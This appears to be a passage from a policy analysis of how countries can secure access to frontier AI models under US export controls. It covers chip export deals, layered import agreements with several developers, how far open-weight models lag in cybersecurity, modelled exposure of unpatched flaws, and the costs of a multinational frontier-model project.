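Much of the help concerns chips. In November the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced an agreement that allows exports to Qatar of advanced American chips worth tens of billions of dollars. The chips would let Qatar run models at home, but would not give it earlier access to the next model like Mythos. Other countries are finding chips harder to buy. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report, describes a new rule that extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

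The best opportunity for early access may be the programme's second route, which opened on 30 November. Companies can now apply for support for one specific foreign deal without supplying a complete package. A government could ask a developer and a security firm to propose a project to protect its hospitals, with a testing window before each major model release. The Commerce Department would have to consider the early-access clause when reviewing the deal. The department might refuse, but the government would find out before spending anything. If the department agreed, withdrawing the access later would be somewhat more awkward for it.

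### Leicht's layered import agreements

A single contract leaves a country dependent on one company, however good its terms are. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht proposes government-backed framework agreements with several major developers. Each would set out what the government receives and what guarantees the country's businesses get when they buy from the same developer. He thinks ordinary subscriptions are too unreliable for an economy to depend on, because AI companies are young and often change their prices and products. He considers most of OpenAI's existing country deals too narrow to supply a whole economy.

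Leicht separates three risks, because a protection that works against one may be useless against another.

| Risk | How it could happen | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Worse terms | The developer raises prices or stops supplying its full-strength model | Several suppliers, and software that lets departments swap models |
| Squeezed supply | The developer diverts scarce computing power to training or to American customers | Data centres in different countries with different operators, and some domestic capacity |
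| Complete cut-off | The exporter switches the models off | Secure domestic computers for national-security work, and a weaker model from a close ally as a fallback |

The second risk deserves more attention because a country cannot stockpile AI capacity as it can oil or vaccines, and a developer can always blame a shortage on technical problems. Leicht proposes spreading use across providers in places such as Norway, the Gulf and the buyer's own country. This helps against a local shortage, but an export order on a model would affect all those places at once.

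Leicht suggests that European allies could jointly keep a company like Mistral viable as a fallback in case of a complete cut-off. He would not force businesses to use it in normal times, since they would fall behind rivals with better models. He calls a cut-off a nuclear option because it would badly damage the exporter's reputation and its companies. The June order suggests that American officials are more willing to cut off access than this implies, at least for a few weeks.

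Even so, layered agreements would have helped in June, because the order covered only two models from one developer. A ministry with a second contract could have moved its work from Fable 5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, provided it had already tested both models and kept its software compatible with each. If an order covered every American developer, the country would have only its domestic computers and the fallback model, and the computers would be useful only if they already held a model that the country could legally run.

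Leicht's protections are designed to keep a service running after release. A government that also wants early access would have to add it to the part of each agreement that covers the government's own use. Early access should be easier to get with several developers under contract, since one might agree to it to win business from the others.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A buyer can negotiate harder if it has an alternative. Open-weight models are the most readily available one, and nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a government has downloaded. They are also cheap. ORF Middle East reported that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models in April, they cost about a seventh as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

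Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on what they measure. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) reported that some open models lagged by only three months in certain capabilities, but that open models in general lagged by more than six. Both figures date from November 2025, so newer models may have changed the gap.

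In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity specifically. This figure is more relevant to a cyber agency than a general estimate, because a model can nearly match the leaders at general tasks and still be much worse at finding security flaws. CAISI estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, but that estimate covered only one model.

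A comparison with public models also leaves out those the public cannot use. If a developer holds its best model back for three months, an open-weight model that is three months behind the public ones is even further behind the frontier. Anthropic's pause on general releases could therefore make open-weight models appear to be catching up while they fall further behind the best models withheld from the public, which is the gap that worries governments.

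Open-weight models do not give defenders a head start, because criminals can download them on the same day. They also bring other kinds of dependence. ORF Middle East notes that their developers usually keep the training data and methods secret, so a buyer may not be able to rule out a backdoor. It also expects American trade and security agencies to scrutinize countries that use Chinese models on a large scale more closely, as they did with Huawei's network equipment. Leicht warns that Chinese developers could stop releasing their best models once other countries rely on them.

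Open-weight models are good enough to strengthen a buyer's position on price and continuity. A ministry that has tested one on its routine work can credibly threaten to switch to it for that work. It can't credibly threaten to switch when searching for the flaws that are hardest to find, because that is where it most needs the developer's newest model.

### What a six-month lag could cost a defender

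Suppose a country relies only on open-weight models to check its tax, benefits and hospital software, which contains 1,000 serious flaws. In Anthropic's test on published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered about 90%, 11 percentage points more than Mythos 5.1 had ten weeks earlier. At that rate of progress, a model six months older than Mythos 5.2 would find about 60%. An attacker with the newest model would then find 900 of the country's flaws, while defenders using the older model would find 600. If the attacker's 900 included all of those 600, the attacker would know of 300 flaws that the defenders had missed.

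Those 300 flaws would stay open until the defenders got a model that could find them and then fixed them. The table uses the British government's old and new repair times, 50 days and eight days, and assumes that each side finds the flaws as soon as it has a suitable model.

| When the defenders get the model | Days exposed with 50-day repairs | Days exposed with 8-day repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days before the attacker | 22 | 0 |
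| The same day | 50 | 8 |
| Six months (183 days) after | 233 | 191 |

Faster repairs reduce the exposure by 84% when defenders have same-day access, but by only 18% with a six-month lag, because the defenders spend most of the time unaware of the flaws. The problem continues after six months because by then the attacker has a newer model and can see another group of flaws that the defenders cannot.

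The example is deliberately harsh because it assumes that the attacker has the best model in the world. This is most plausible for a hostile state with its own developers or a criminal who has bypassed a public model's safeguards. Many criminals will use the same open-weight models as the defenders, which puts them in the table's middle row. Other organisations will find and fix many flaws in widely used software, so the lag matters most for programs that only this country uses.

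Leicht thinks a lead of a few months in cyber capabilities alone has a fairly limited effect. He told the podcast host Tom Reed in June that he worries more about research and manufacturing, where a small lead could grow as the leader uses each advance to reach the next one sooner.

Few countries would have to accept the full lag. Most can buy closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5 once they are on general sale and can apply for versions with fewer cyber restrictions. A sensible cyber agency would use the best closed model it can get and keep an open-weight one installed and tested in case it loses access.

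### Building a frontier model together

Countries could also stop depending on foreign developers by building a frontier model together. They would have access to the model during training and decide when to release it. None of the contracts above offers comparable access or control, but building a frontier model would be extremely expensive.

The most prominent plan is a blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, published by Oxford's AI governance institute. They argue that "bridge powers", meaning countries with considerable AI talent and resources but too little to compete alone, could reach the frontier by combining their computers, researchers and data. Training a model costs roughly the same however many people later use it, so ten countries splitting the cost would each pay much less than one country training it alone. The plan also relies on persuading researchers to return home. Of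 the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

Abecassis and colleagues compare a partnership with three other ways to get advanced AI. Buying closed models is cheap at first but leaves a country at risk of being cut off. Open models reduce that risk but lag behind, and separate national champions duplicate each other's spending. They conclude that only a partnership can be competitive, independent and affordable. They may be too confident about affordability. They projected that by 2028 a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, but a developer may need several of each. They warn readers to treat these projections with caution.

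Leicht tried to price the whole project and arrived at about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, and data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other ways to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for the shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies, such as parts of Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
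| Early computing power, before the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht admits that his figures for chips and data centres could be far off, but he includes costs that Abecassis and colleagues mostly leave out, such as experiments between training runs and the money needed to maintain voters' support. The five large European computing centres in the Oxford plan would have at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, or about half a million in total, which is a sixth of what Leicht thinks the project needs.

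He also expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. He told Reed this in June, so by that estimate the project would now cost about $600 billion. He does not expect it to happen.

Securing American technology may be harder than raising the money. The project would need American chips, and at first American coding agents, to build a rival to American models, and Washington could block both. Leicht proposes that the coalition jointly threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and other supplies, largely to push Nvidia to lobby for continued sales. The United States would have to concede less than if the coalition demanded early access to models, which makes the threat slightly more believable. But the coalition would have to hold together for years while the United States offered individual members better deals to leave. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or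 South Korea would reliably join.

In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey make a different argument for the project, which is that even guaranteed access to an American model gives Europe no say in how the developer trains it or how much risk it accepts. Members of a partnership would make those decisions themselves. Newer techniques can also spread one training run across data centres in several countries, so no single site would need all the power. But nobody has yet shown that the most promising of these techniques work for the largest models, and Europe has only about a tenth as much computing power for AI as the United States.

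A cheaper option is a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends one to keep the market competitive. Leicht objects that such a "fast-follower" would not be good enough if Washington withheld the best models, which is the situation that would justify building it, and that countries could otherwise buy those models. He also expects American resistance to an open model only four months behind. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, he says that terrorists could use it and that it would undercut the companies whose revenue depends on selling exclusive models.

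Leicht's first objection is less convincing for cyber defence. A restricted model is also unavailable to most criminals, so a defender with a good second-best model could still keep up with them, though perhaps not with a hostile state. A shared model would give buyers an alternative to Chinese models, and they could inspect how it was trained. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj worries that Leicht's all-or-nothing standard could become an excuse for doing nothing.

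Brookings, a Washington think tank, accepts that no coalition can match American spending. Five big technology companies are expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. Brookings suggests that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where security and legal control matter more than cost. A shared model for finding flaws in hospital and government software would fit that description. It would probably find fewer flaws than the newest American model, but its owners could keep using it during an export ban.
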